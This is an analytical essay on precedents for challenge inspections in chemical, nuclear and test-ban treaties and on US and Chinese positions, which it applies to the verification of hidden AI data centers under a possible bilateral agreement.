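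Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, five European governments announced that samples showed he had been killed with epibatidine, a frog toxin. On March 5, 2026, they requested clarification from Russia, a milder procedure, but still did not demand an inspection. The OPCW's Executive Council circulated Russia's answer eight days later (OPCW, *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation*, 2026). France took the matter up again in May (OPCW, *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)*, 2026). In July, Russia's envoy denied that his country was unwilling to cooperate and said it had given every explanation on time, the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported.

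Syria is a more serious case because it hid actual weapons. It joined the convention in 2013, and within a year the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything it declared. But President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz, *Chemical Security Is National Security*, 2026). An attack on the town of Douma in April 2018 killed about 43 people, and the United States, Britain and France responded with air strikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) argued for a challenge inspection instead.

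The OPCW could never confirm that Assad's declaration was complete. After his fall in December 2024, inspectors searched suspected sites with the new government's help, and in May 2026 they reported dozens of undeclared munitions, including bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Libya also did not declare some munitions filled with mustard agent, which became known only after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. For years, any other OPCW member could have demanded a visit to look for these weapons.

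### Why governments hold back

A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing looks foolish, and it may clear a guilty country. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense specialist at George Mason University, told RFE/RL in 2021 that Russia had had plenty of time to clean any site where it made Novichok. He thought a challenge inspection would be very risky unless Britain knew exactly where to take samples. If Britain did know, its choice of site might reveal its intelligence source. American officials who learned of a hidden data center from a Chinese engineer would have the same problem, and might forgo an inspection so that the engineer could keep reporting.

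The accused country might also retaliate by demanding to inspect one of the accuser's bases. It is hard to know how much this has mattered, since governments rarely give it as their reason for not requesting an inspection. Russia has shown that it will make accusations of its own. Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) notes that Russia took a complaint about American biological research in Ukraine to the UN Security Council, which rejected it. The risk of retaliation would be greater in a treaty with two members, because a country angry about an inspection would have only one other country to inspect.

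Governments also have less confrontational alternatives to challenge inspections. The OPCW has sent specially arranged missions to Syria, Ukraine, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany and Britain, sometimes at the host's request. These missions can identify the chemical used without a formal accusation against the host. But they usually depend on the host's cooperation, so they are a poor substitute when the host is the suspect.

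Preparations for challenge inspections have suffered because the procedure has gone unused for so long. By May 2025, 51 members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had not told it where inspectors should enter their country, and 107 had given it no information about radio frequencies. The OPCW considers itself ready and trains for challenge inspections, including an exercise in Slovakia with real chemical agents. But its inspectors normally serve no more than seven years, and none of their predecessors carried out a real challenge inspection. The United States and China could avoid these problems by holding regular practice visits at sites that neither side suspects.

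### What North Korea refused in 1993

North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992. The next month, it declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium, all in 1990. IAEA inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste and found that they could not have come from the same batch. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, told the Security Council that they were like two gloves that didn't match (IAEA 1993). There had to be more plutonium, but the samples couldn't show whether it was grams or kilograms.

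Satellite photographs from another country showed two nearby sites where the missing waste might be. IAEA officials had visited one in September 1992. Their hosts said it was a one-story building, and the officials saw only military equipment. Photographs taken during construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping now concealed. Someone had covered the other site with earth, erased the road and planted trees.

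Blix first asked informally for another visit, thinking North Korea would find that easier to accept. On February 9, 1993, he formally demanded a special inspection, the IAEA's first such demand for an undeclared site. North Korea replied that both sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work. It also objected to the agency's use of information from another country, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). Blix offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets but insisted that putting military equipment on a site did not exempt it from inspection.

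The IAEA's board looked at the photographs in a closed session and backed the demand. On March 12, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On April 1, the board found it in breach of its inspection agreement and referred the case to the Security Council.

The council only asked North Korea to reconsider, with China abstaining, and the United States opened direct talks. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In September, its atomic energy minister told the IAEA that the whole dispute was political and pointed to those talks, according to a United Nations record. The following March, North Korea blocked inspectors from doing some of the agreed work, even at a plant it had declared, the IAEA reported.

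In October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its nuclear program in exchange for fuel oil and help building two reactors, but the deal was collapsing by 2003 (PBS 2003). The deal had postponed any visit to the two waste sites for years, and none ever took place. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The IAEA could not enforce its right to inspect because it had no penalty that North Korea feared more than inspection. The right was still useful, because North Korea's refusal was a formal breach that the IAEA's board could act on without resolving the technical questions about plutonium or proving what was under the building. The original suspicion came from measurements at a declared site, much as a gap in a country's chip declarations could prompt an AI inspection.

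The IAEA is not publicly known to have demanded a special inspection of an undeclared site since it did so in North Korea in 1993. In 2007, Israel bombed a building in Syria that the United States said was a reactor. Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and then refused to let them return, but the IAEA never demanded a special inspection. It has been much more willing to investigate suspected sites under the Additional Protocol, the wider inspection rules adopted in 1997. Baker attributes this to such investigations being much less difficult politically.

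A similar approach worked between Cold War armies. Under the 1986 Stockholm agreement on military exercises in Europe, a country that doubted another's compliance could send inspectors within 36 hours. The host had to accept up to three visits a year but could close sensitive points to inspectors. American inspectors went to a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, and such visits soon became routine. The inspectors were looking for large troop movements, which are much less secret than the inside of a weapons laboratory. Still, governments seem more willing to request inspections when a treaty sets an annual allowance than when a request amounts to an accusation of cheating.

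### The quarrel over "anywhere, anytime" in Iran

In April 2015, during negotiations over the nuclear deal with Iran, President Obama's deputy national security adviser, Ben Rhodes, promised "anywhere, anytime, 24/7 access" to Iran's existing nuclear facilities. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz used the same phrase for suspected sites, but only "in the sense of a well-defined process with a well-defined end time", according to the American Jewish Committee. On June 30, two leading Republicans, Ed Royce and Mitch McConnell, insisted that the final deal include the promise, according to The Wall Street Journal. The final deal did not include it, and Rhodes and Moniz backed away from their statements.

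Under the deal, the IAEA would first tell Iran what it suspected and ask for an explanation. If the answer didn't satisfy it, the agency could request access to the site, and this request started the clock:

- up to 14 days for Iran and the IAEA to agree on terms
- up to 7 days for a commission of the deal's eight parties to decide what Iran must do
- up to 3 days for Iran to do it

These periods add up to 24 days. A decision needed five votes, and the United States and the Europeans had five between them, according to NIAC's *Verification Under the Iran Deal*, so Iran, Russia and China could not block an inspection. If Iran still refused, it risked the return of UN sanctions, according to The Japan Times (2015). The deal's wording also let Iran avoid openly admitting that foreigners could enter its military sites.

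In *Iran Inspections in 24 Days?*, Fradkin and Libby argued that Iran could delay inspectors for three months or more under the 2015 nuclear deal. Their argument was plausible because the deal set no deadline for the exchange of explanations before the 24-day limit began. The Bipartisan Policy Center thought the deal's verification should be judged by access to undeclared sites, since Iran would probably cheat there.

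Iran had failed to declare three of its four enrichment sites as the rules required, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015). Carnegie also noted that the nuclear deal with Iran let inspectors enter military sites when they had evidence of hidden nuclear work. Nonproliferation experts quoted in The Himalayan Times' *US, Iran finesse inspections of military sites in nuclear deal* said that only a country defeated in war would accept inspections anywhere at any time.

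Nobody is known to have used the full 24-day process for resolving access disputes under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal before President Trump left the deal in May 2018. The IAEA instead relied on the Additional Protocol, which Iran had agreed to apply. In January 2020, it asked to visit two undeclared sites. Iran refused for seven months, then agreed in August after the agency's board had called on it to cooperate. Inspectors found particles of processed uranium at both sites. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

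Inspections of suspected sites found violations, but only because uranium is so hard to clean up. Seven months would have been ample time to remove every chip from a data center.

### Empty rooms at Parchin

The IAEA and Iran had a dispute over access to Parchin, a military complex southeast of Tehran. Inspectors visited parts of it in 2005 and found nothing suspicious. The agency later received information that Iran had installed a large steel chamber in another building there, to test explosives for a nuclear weapon. It asked to see that building in early 2012, and Iran refused. Over the next three years, satellite photographs showed Iran demolishing nearby structures, removing soil and laying asphalt.

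Iran finally allowed sampling in September 2015, under a confidential arrangement separate from the nuclear deal. Iranian technicians collected the samples themselves. Iran said no inspectors were present, while the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said the agency had monitored the process and could vouch for the results. Critics in Congress compared the arrangement to letting an athlete run his own drug test. Amano visited the building and found it newly renovated, with no equipment inside.

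The IAEA reported in December that it had found two particles of uranium that appeared to be man-made, too few to prove that Iran had used nuclear material there. Its evidence did not support Iran's claim that the building had stored chemicals for making explosives. The agency also said that Iran's work at the site had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there. Its board then closed the investigation, partly to let the nuclear deal go ahead.

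Supporters and critics of the deal could both cite this result. Inspectors had entered a building on a military complex that Iran had kept closed for more than three years, and their evidence contradicted Iran's account. But the delay left them unable to determine what had happened there, and the concession on who took the samples made the evidence easier to dispute. Evidence gathered under an AI agreement could be disputed in the same way if the agreement let the host's technicians open the racks and count the chips while inspectors watched on a screen.

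### Iraq after the Gulf War

In April 1991, the UN Security Council decided to keep sanctions on Iraq until it gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA inspected nuclear sites, and a new UN body, UNSCOM, inspected chemical, biological and missile sites. Iraq obstructed both for years.

In September 1991, Iraqi forces held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad parking lot for four days because the inspectors refused to surrender documents about Iraq's nuclear weapons program. The Security Council backed the inspectors, and they left with the documents. In July 1992, Iraq kept another team out of the Ministry of Agriculture, where the team suspected Iraq was storing weapons records. The inspectors watched the building from their cars for 17 days but withdrew when the crowds outside became violent. After threats of air strikes, Iraq let in a team with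 no Americans, 23 days after the first attempt. That team found nothing important, and nobody could say whether the records had ever been there.

Inspectors could visit a site without discovering its purpose. In 1991, UNSCOM inspectors visited Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons factory, and Iraq told them it made animal feed. The best evidence against this claim came from foreign suppliers' records, which showed that Iraq had bought many tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, and revealed much more the next month, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. UNSCOM destroyed the plant in 1996.

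In 1996, Iraq accepted special rules for sensitive sites that let a few inspectors enter while others watched the perimeter. It still kept inspectors out of Saddam Hussein's palaces until February 1998, when UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated access to eight presidential sites on the condition that diplomats accompany them. The inspectors found no banned weapons there. Iraq stopped cooperating again later that year, and in December the inspectors left shortly before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. UN weapons inspectors did not return for almost four years.

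The inspections in Iraq had achieved more than many people realized. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no active program to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But Iraq's obstruction had helped convince Washington that it still had something to hide. Iraq was partly protecting Saddam's security and its own reputation for strength. It also feared spying, with some reason, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

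Iraq's case is a warning against presuming that a country which refuses an AI inspection must be hiding a data center.

### Whether an unused right deters anyone

Defenders of the Chemical Weapons Convention can argue that nobody has needed a challenge inspection because the threat of one has deterred countries that might have built secret factories. No member is known to have secretly built a Cold War-scale chemical weapons program after joining.

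Skeptics answer that the threat of a challenge inspection stops being believable if no government ever requests one. Syria and Libya hid chemical weapons despite the threat, and the United States has formally accused Russia of keeping an undeclared chemical weapons program but has not asked to inspect it. A government thinking of cheating could reasonably conclude that an accusation would lead to diplomatic letters rather than an inspection.

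A simple formula shows what the two sides disagree about:

expected cost of cheating = chance of a challenge × chance that it finds the violation × cost of being caught

Skeptics think the chance that a member will demand an inspection is close to zero. The convention's record cannot quite prove this. Suppose members had good reason to demand an inspection on ten occasions, with the same chance of a demand each time. If that chance were 26 percent, the probability of no demand on any of the ten would be about 5 percent. A chance that high is therefore unlikely but not ruled out. If an inspection would find the violation half the time, a cheater would face at most about a 13 percent risk of detection on each such occasion. That might deter a government that badly feared exposure, but not one already under sanctions.

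Records of governments' private deliberations would be better evidence. Syria's new government had given OPCW inspectors more than 60,000 pages of documents and arranged 32 visits for them, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. If the documents show that Assad's officials kept stockpiles small or moved them for fear of a surprise visit, the right to demand inspections had some effect. If no one mentioned such a visit, the skeptics would have a much stronger case.

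The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous biological weapons program after joining. There has been no chemical weapons program on that scale since the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members request challenge inspections, took effect in 1997. This is consistent with the argument that the right to request them deters cheating, but the comparison can't show how much that right contributed, because the chemical convention also has routine inspections of declared plants and took effect after the Cold War.

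Researchers could also study what governments disclose when inspectors gain wider access. South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004. That August, the government told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. It said it had discovered the experiment while preparing its declarations under the protocol. This disclosure is probably the best evidence that giving inspectors a right to wider access can change a government's behavior before they use that right at a particular site. However, the IAEA was already using the same right in other countries.

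Skeptics seem right to doubt that challenge inspections deter small programs or governments that expect no serious punishment. Deterrence is more plausible for large factories, which would be hard to clean up after a challenge. If the United States and China wanted an inspection right to deter cheating, they would do better to use it several times a year from the start than to save it for a crisis.

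### Emptying a laboratory and emptying a data center

Large data centers are more like the factories that the Chemical Weapons Convention was designed to detect than the laboratories that have recently caused it problems. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that the toxin epibatidine in a recent case was probably made in an ordinary laboratory, where the traces would be easy to remove before inspectors arrived. Clearing a data center with 10,000 H100s, housed in 1,250 servers, would take 1,250 hours of labor if two people needed half an hour to disconnect each server and load it onto a truck.

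To finish within 24 hours, the operator would need about 52 people working at any moment, or about 156 across three shifts. Under Iran's 24-day procedure, seven people working normal hours could finish in time. These figures are rough, but they show why the notice period matters much more for AI than for nuclear material: AI leaves no trace equivalent to uranium particles.

Violations would also be easier to prove with chips than with chemicals if inspectors arrive in time. Many toxic chemicals have legitimate uses, so an accuser often has to show what a country intended to do with them. An AI agreement could make it a violation to possess more than a certain number of undeclared chips, whatever their use. Inspectors would then not have to recover a deleted model or prove that a training run had taken place.

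The advantage disappears at a site with only ten servers, which the operator could empty long before the inspectors arrived.

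## What China and the United States have refused to open

Neither government is known to have said publicly whether it would let the other inspect a suspected AI data center. Their likely answers have to be inferred from what they have signed and refused in other fields, mainly nuclear and chemical weapons. Both have let foreign inspectors into sites they declared themselves, but they have been much warier of letting a rival choose the site.

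### The search of the Yinhe

In July 1993, US intelligence concluded that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying two ingredients of poison gas, thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, to Iran. John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, thought the evidence was "solid gold", as he recalled in an interview excerpted in van Heijst's *Spy vs. Spy* (2018).

The CIA worried that if Washington told Beijing what it knew, the Chinese would get rid of the evidence. So American diplomats first asked in general terms whether Chinese law allowed companies to sell such chemicals to Iran. The Foreign Ministry replied the next day that it didn't. The Americans then waited until the ship had left China before making their accusation. With a hidden data center, they would face the same risk of tipping off the Chinese, but they couldn't wait for the building to leave Chinese territory.

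China denied the charge, and American ships and aircraft followed the Yinhe around the Persian Gulf. Tkacik recalled that Beijing at first refused to let anyone search a sovereign ship. But The Independent reported that in August China offered to have the cargo checked at Dubai. Saudi officials eventually led the search at Dammam, Saudi Arabia, with Chinese and American teams present. The container the Americans had singled out held toys and ballpoint pens.

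The State Department admitted that a search of the ship's 600 containers had found neither chemical, but it did not apologize, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. China demanded a public apology and $13 million in damages. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, condemned the United States for pressuring other countries over "unfounded intelligence reports", the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reported. Tkacik said in 2001 that Chinese officials had cited the Yinhe ever since to dismiss American intelligence.

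Even after the search, some officials in Washington still believed that the chemicals had been on board when the ship left China and that someone had unloaded or dumped them on the way. Tkacik never worked out whether China had planted a false lead or the Americans had been wrong. An AI inspection that found an empty hall could easily end the same way, with Beijing calling the intelligence false and Washington insisting that the chips had been there.

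China did agree to a search outside its territory, led by officials from a third country, with Chinese officials able to watch everything. These conditions made the search easier to accept, but China was also under pressure from the US Navy. The search doesn't suggest that China would let Americans onto a military base.

### Votes and evidence in the test ban talks

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began four months after the search. The treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Its network of more than 300 monitoring stations detected all six North Korean tests, according to *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026). If a signal is ambiguous, a member can ask for an on-site inspection.

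The test ban treaty negotiations were the first multilateral disarmament talks in which China took part from beginning to end, according to CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a summary of a 1998 report by the Chinese arms control specialist Zou Yunhua. In the later stages, China held out for safeguards against abuse of on-site inspections and for a rule that the treaty would take effect only after every country capable of testing had joined. Other delegations were stubborn too. Canada's Mark Moher, who moderated the talks on inspections, told the Conference on Disarmament in 1996 that many still seemed to be "digging deeper trenches" as a June deadline approached.

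One dispute was over how many votes an inspection should need. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. The test ban treaty reverses this, as China wanted, and requires approval from at least 30 of its council's 51 members. A country can therefore avoid an inspection if 22 members abstain or vote no.

The other dispute was over the evidence for inspection requests. China wanted requests to rest on data from the shared monitoring network, while the United States also wanted to use its own satellites and other national technical means. The final text allows both kinds of evidence. China's disarmament ambassador, Sha Zukang, later complained that it gave them equal standing, which China had opposed throughout the talks, according to the Indian research institute CAPSS (2026). Tkacik believed that Sha was also the official who had answered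 the American question about chemical exports in 1993.

China's complaint was reasonable, because few countries have good spy satellites, and those that do can choose which pictures to show. But excluding such evidence would also have helped any country whose tests were too small for the network to identify.

The same position would be a bigger problem in an AI agreement, because no international network can detect a hidden data center. If China refused to accept evidence from American intelligence, the United States could base a request only on information the two governments shared, such as a gap in the chip records. This is an inference about what China might demand. In 1996 China did not get its way on evidence but was still the second country to sign the test ban treaty, after the United States, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test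 Ban Treaty*.

Neither country has ratified the treaty, however, and inspections can begin only once it takes effect. China donated two gas detectors for a large practice inspection in 2014, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and it operates monitoring stations on its own territory. But China had blocked access to data from its seismic sensors, according to a 2020 State Department report described in PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*.

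The United States has since accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test, which China denies. Weitz's *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations* gives an estimated yield equivalent to only about five tons of conventional explosive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that a foundation examined the seismic evidence and could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. An on-site inspection might have helped settle the question, but neither government has accepted one.

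### Where China admits inspectors

China was wary of challenge inspections before the Yinhe affair. When it signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, it declared that members should not abuse such inspections to harm the security of countries with no connection to chemical weapons. When it ratified the convention in 1997, it added that it was "firmly opposed" to any abuse that endangered its sovereignty and security. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* reproduces both declarations.

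The declarations do not define abuse. They also do not release China from its obligations, because the convention forbids reservations to its articles. China is therefore legally bound to accept a challenge inspection anywhere on its territory, including a military base, though nobody has tested whether it would.

China does accept routine chemical inspections. It had received 701 by the end of 2024, more than any other country, according to *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a government white paper from the State Council Information Office. Of these, 508 were at civilian industrial plants. The total in June 2011 was 260, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, so China has since received about 33 inspections a year on average.

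Chinese officials and factory managers therefore have long experience with foreigners checking equipment and records, which is a promising precedent for monitoring declared commercial data centers. But those inspectors worked for an international organization and visited plants that China had declared. China might object more to inspectors who worked directly for the US government.

China has also accepted some checks on its army. In 1997 it signed an agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan that limited forces within 100 kilometers of their shared borders and provided for inspections. The zone was fixed in advance, and inspectors counted troops and conventional weapons. The agreement opened some Chinese military sites to foreigners, but it fell far short of giving them a right to visit any base they chose.

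### What China keeps secret

China has been least willing to open up about nuclear weapons. In the white paper, China's State Council Information Office argues that each country should decide voluntarily how transparent to be, based on its own circumstances. It considers transparency about "intentions and policies" the most useful kind at present. China publishes its policy of never using nuclear weapons first, but not how many warheads it has or where it keeps them.

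China has repeatedly refused to join the United States and Russia in three-way nuclear talks. In July 2020, Fu Cong, the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, said China would be happy to take part if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level. In August 2025, a ministry spokesman called the idea neither reasonable nor realistic. The white paper repeats the general position that the countries with the largest arsenals must make deep cuts first, and that the others will join "when conditions are ripe".

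By common estimates from 2025, China had about 600 warheads and the United States had about 3,700 in its military stockpile. The smaller arsenal depends more on concealment, because an attacker who knew where every weapon was might hope to destroy them all. China therefore has a real military reason for secrecy, though it may also be hiding other things.

How far this reasoning applies to AI is uncertain. China is much closer to the United States in AI than it was in nuclear weapons when it first refused the talks, so it would have a weaker case for waiting until the Americans made cuts. But China has fewer advanced chips, so its negotiators could argue that the country with more computing power should reduce first.

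China's secrecy laws would also hinder inspections. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers secrets in defense, science and technology, and prohibits opening restricted military zones to outsiders without official approval. The Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without approval. A 2023 revision extended the Counter-Espionage Law to documents and data bearing on national security, even if they are not formally secret.

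Under the approval clauses, the government could authorize an inspection without repealing these laws. Proposals for AI verification also rely heavily on whistleblowers and staff interviews, which are harder to accommodate. An engineer who told American inspectors about an undeclared site on a base could face prosecution for espionage. An engineer who helped Chinese inspectors would face a similar threat under American law, and both countries allow the death penalty in the gravest cases. An agreement would have to protect such witnesses explicitly, and each government would have to change or suspend parts of its criminal law.

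China does not oppose verification in principle. In *Positions and views of the Government of China* (2025), a submission to the United Nations, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs accepted that effective verification makes nuclear disarmament agreements more credible. But it said that verification must belong to a specific treaty rather than follow a universal template, that decisions must be made by consensus, and that the work should start with the easier tasks. If Beijing applied these conditions to AI, it would want to settle the limits before discussing inspectors, and would probably begin with declared commercial sites.

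### What Beijing has said about AI

The white paper has a section on military AI, which calls for human control of weapons and a broad international framework under the United Nations. It does not mention inspections or verification. Its section on cyberspace asserts each country's jurisdiction over the information infrastructure and data on its territory. A Chinese negotiator could cite that principle against foreign meters in a Chinese data center, but the principle does not rule them out, because a government can consent to a meter in a building under its jurisdiction.

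China's preference for working through the United Nations could complicate a two-country agreement. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) noted that American and Chinese policy statements differ on the role of bodies like the United Nations in overseeing AI. But the two governments have begun a bilateral dialogue on AI, so China does not insist on the United Nations for everything.

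The closest thing to an official Chinese position on monitoring hardware came in July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip. The regulator cited proposals by American lawmakers to require exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The proposals were meant to enforce export controls on China, not to create a mutual arrangement, so the episode does not show that China would reject tracking under a treaty. But Chinese officials would be suspicious of any American device in a Chinese data center.

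Chinese scholars have been willing to go further. Song Yuxin, Lu Chuanying, Zhang Xueyu and Wang Dong co-wrote Shih and colleagues' joint paper on verification, which considers the possibilities and limits of US–China cooperation and how the two countries could develop verification methods they both trust. They call for consultation with public authorities before anyone settles on particular arrangements. Their participation suggests that the subject is open for discussion in China, but it does not commit the government to anything.

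### How Washington retreated from its own proposal

In the 1980s, the United States was the country demanding sweeping inspections. During the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, American negotiators proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile-related facilities, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). In April 1984, Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a draft chemical weapons treaty that would have allowed inspections of government sites on 24 hours' notice. Moscow objected that the draft was one-sided because the Soviet state owned all its factories, while private companies owned most American ones. The same imbalance could arise with AI if an agreement gave inspectors better access to government data centers than to private ones.

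The Soviet Union rejected the early missile proposals, suspecting that the Americans would use them to learn the strengths and weaknesses of its weapons. It changed its position under Mikhail Gorbachev. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet leaders came to think their military was resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. In August 1987, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted challenge inspections for chemical weapons, with no right to refuse.

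Americans now had to consider what Soviet inspectors might learn at American plants about stealth aircraft, radar and manufacturing methods. Even some experts who usually supported arms control worried about "Soviets crawling around our most sensitive production facilities", and the CIA recommended having no inspections at all. That same August, the United States dropped its demand in the missile talks to be allowed to inspect anywhere. Coe and Vaynman conclude that American policymakers had decided they could not accept their own proposal.

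The missile treaty signed that December limited inspections to agreed sites, including the gates of the factories at Votkinsk and Magna. In the chemical talks, the United States supported broader inspections for longer, but in 1991 it joined Australia, Britain and Japan in proposing weaker rules.

The United States retreated from its demands for missile inspections when it became possible that the Soviet Union would agree to them. There was a respectable argument for the retreat, though it had been just as true when the United States was asking for more. Because the treaty would eliminate an entire class of weapons, a single banned missile seen anywhere would prove a violation, so the two countries could manage with less inspection than if each had kept some of those missiles.

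American politicians can easily demand unlimited access to Chinese bases while everyone expects China to refuse. If China accepted, the US government would have to decide whether to open its own bases on the same terms.

### The 1998 law and later exceptions

The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997. The law Congress passed in October 1998 to implement it lets the president refuse an inspection of any facility in the country if the inspection might threaten national security interests. The convention contains no such exception, so a president who refused a valid challenge inspection on these grounds would break the treaty. No president has had to decide whether to use this power, because no country has demanded a challenge inspection.

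Washington also ruled out sending samples collected on American soil to foreign laboratories. Another government could copy either exception to keep inspectors out or control the evidence they took away. If Congress attached a similar exception to an AI agreement, Beijing would surely claim the same one, and the agreement would be much weaker.

The United States accepted the whole standard text of the IAEA's Additional Protocol but kept the right to exclude activities of direct national security significance, along with the places and information connected to them. Its version took effect in 2009. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that the inspections would endanger security and business secrets without catching cheaters.

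In its white paper, China supports a binding verification protocol for biological weapons. Beijing risks little by supporting it while Washington is opposed, so this is weak evidence of what China would accept in practice. It does show that neither country is always the one asking for more access.

### Who would object to Chinese inspectors

Any agreement that admitted American inspectors to Chinese data centers would presumably admit Chinese inspectors to American ones. Existing US limits on Chinese access make the objections easy to predict. Since April 2025, a law has barred Chinese citizens from the nonpublic areas of American nuclear weapons laboratories unless the energy secretary grants a waiver. That July, after press reports that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems, the company ended the practice and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth banned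 it. Those engineers worked for an American company, and American escorts supervised them, so the Pentagon would probably be at least as worried about inspectors who worked for the Chinese government.

AI companies would mainly worry about theft. A model's parameters fit on a few portable drives, and an experienced engineer could learn something useful from the layout of a training cluster, how its chips are connected, or a few lines of code on a screen. They would also worry about the monitoring instruments, especially network taps. Some company leaders signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but signing it did not commit them to admitting Chinese inspectors.

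The commercial objection is more serious for the country that is ahead, because companies with the best models have the most to lose from a leak. At present those companies are mostly American. China would probably worry more that inspectors might learn about its armed forces and how many chips it had obtained despite export controls. The two governments could therefore accept identical rules but disagree about whether those rules were fair.

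### Why arms control is rare

Both governments' behavior fits a general theory by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman about why countries don't agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so would save them money. The usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a country could remove that fear by letting its rival look wherever it wanted. Something else must make that unattractive.

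Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors searching for forbidden weapons also see other things. A visit to confirm that a base has no banned missiles might show how to attack the base. Monitoring therefore has to reveal cheating without revealing so much that the other side gains a military advantage. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

They express the first requirement in a model with one country that might cheat and another that watches it. In each period, a secret weapons effort has some chance of succeeding, and success soon becomes obvious. If the effort fails, monitoring may still detect it:

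chance that cheating comes to light = chance of success + (1 − chance of success) × chance of detection

Leaving aside the discount that the model applies to future gains, an agreement can deter cheating if:

chance that cheating comes to light × value of the deal ≥ chance of success × prize − cost of trying

The value of the deal is what the two countries together save by avoiding an arms race or war. The prize is how much better off the cheater would be if it succeeded than if it were caught and punished.

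Suppose a secret effort has a 10 percent chance of success and costs 1 unit, the deal is worth 5, and the prize is 30. The right side is then 2, and monitoring must have a one-in-three chance of detecting a failed effort. If the prize rises to 45, the required chance doubles to two in three. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how strongly the required monitoring depends on the size of the prize. Anyone who thinks a secret AI project could give one country a decisive advantage will demand very intrusive monitoring, while someone who expects a modest advantage can accept less intrusive monitoring.

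The second requirement sets an upper limit. If monitoring reveals too much, the watching country might do better by attacking or racing ahead than by keeping the agreement. The country being watched will foresee this and refuse. A deal is possible only if:

least monitoring that deters cheating ≤ most monitoring that is safe to allow

Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring revealed only whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. They show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both countries might arm.

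### How well the theory fits

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers could track its progress without inspectors. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory could switch from civilian planes to bombers. Limiting aircraft would therefore have required inspections. Britain opposed these partly because they would have exposed the "bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty described its depleted military supplies.

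The United States made a similar calculation early in the Cold War. A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide weapons but also expose more American secrets. In 1963, the two countries and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where verification would have required intrusive inspections. An article in War on the Rocks recommends that episode to anyone designing limits on AI.

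Iraq fits the theory particularly well. The security office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programs also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who investigated the concealment would also learn about his security. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, and a government that cites security as its reason for refusing may have other reasons. They argue that the cases are important because those arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. That shows the trade-off arose in some very large arms races, but not how often it was the main obstacle. Vaynman's later book finds that domestic changes, such as a new leader or social unrest, can also make agreements possible. The Soviet decision to accept inspections fits both explanations,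 because a new leader took power and his government then concluded that inspections would reveal less than the military claimed.

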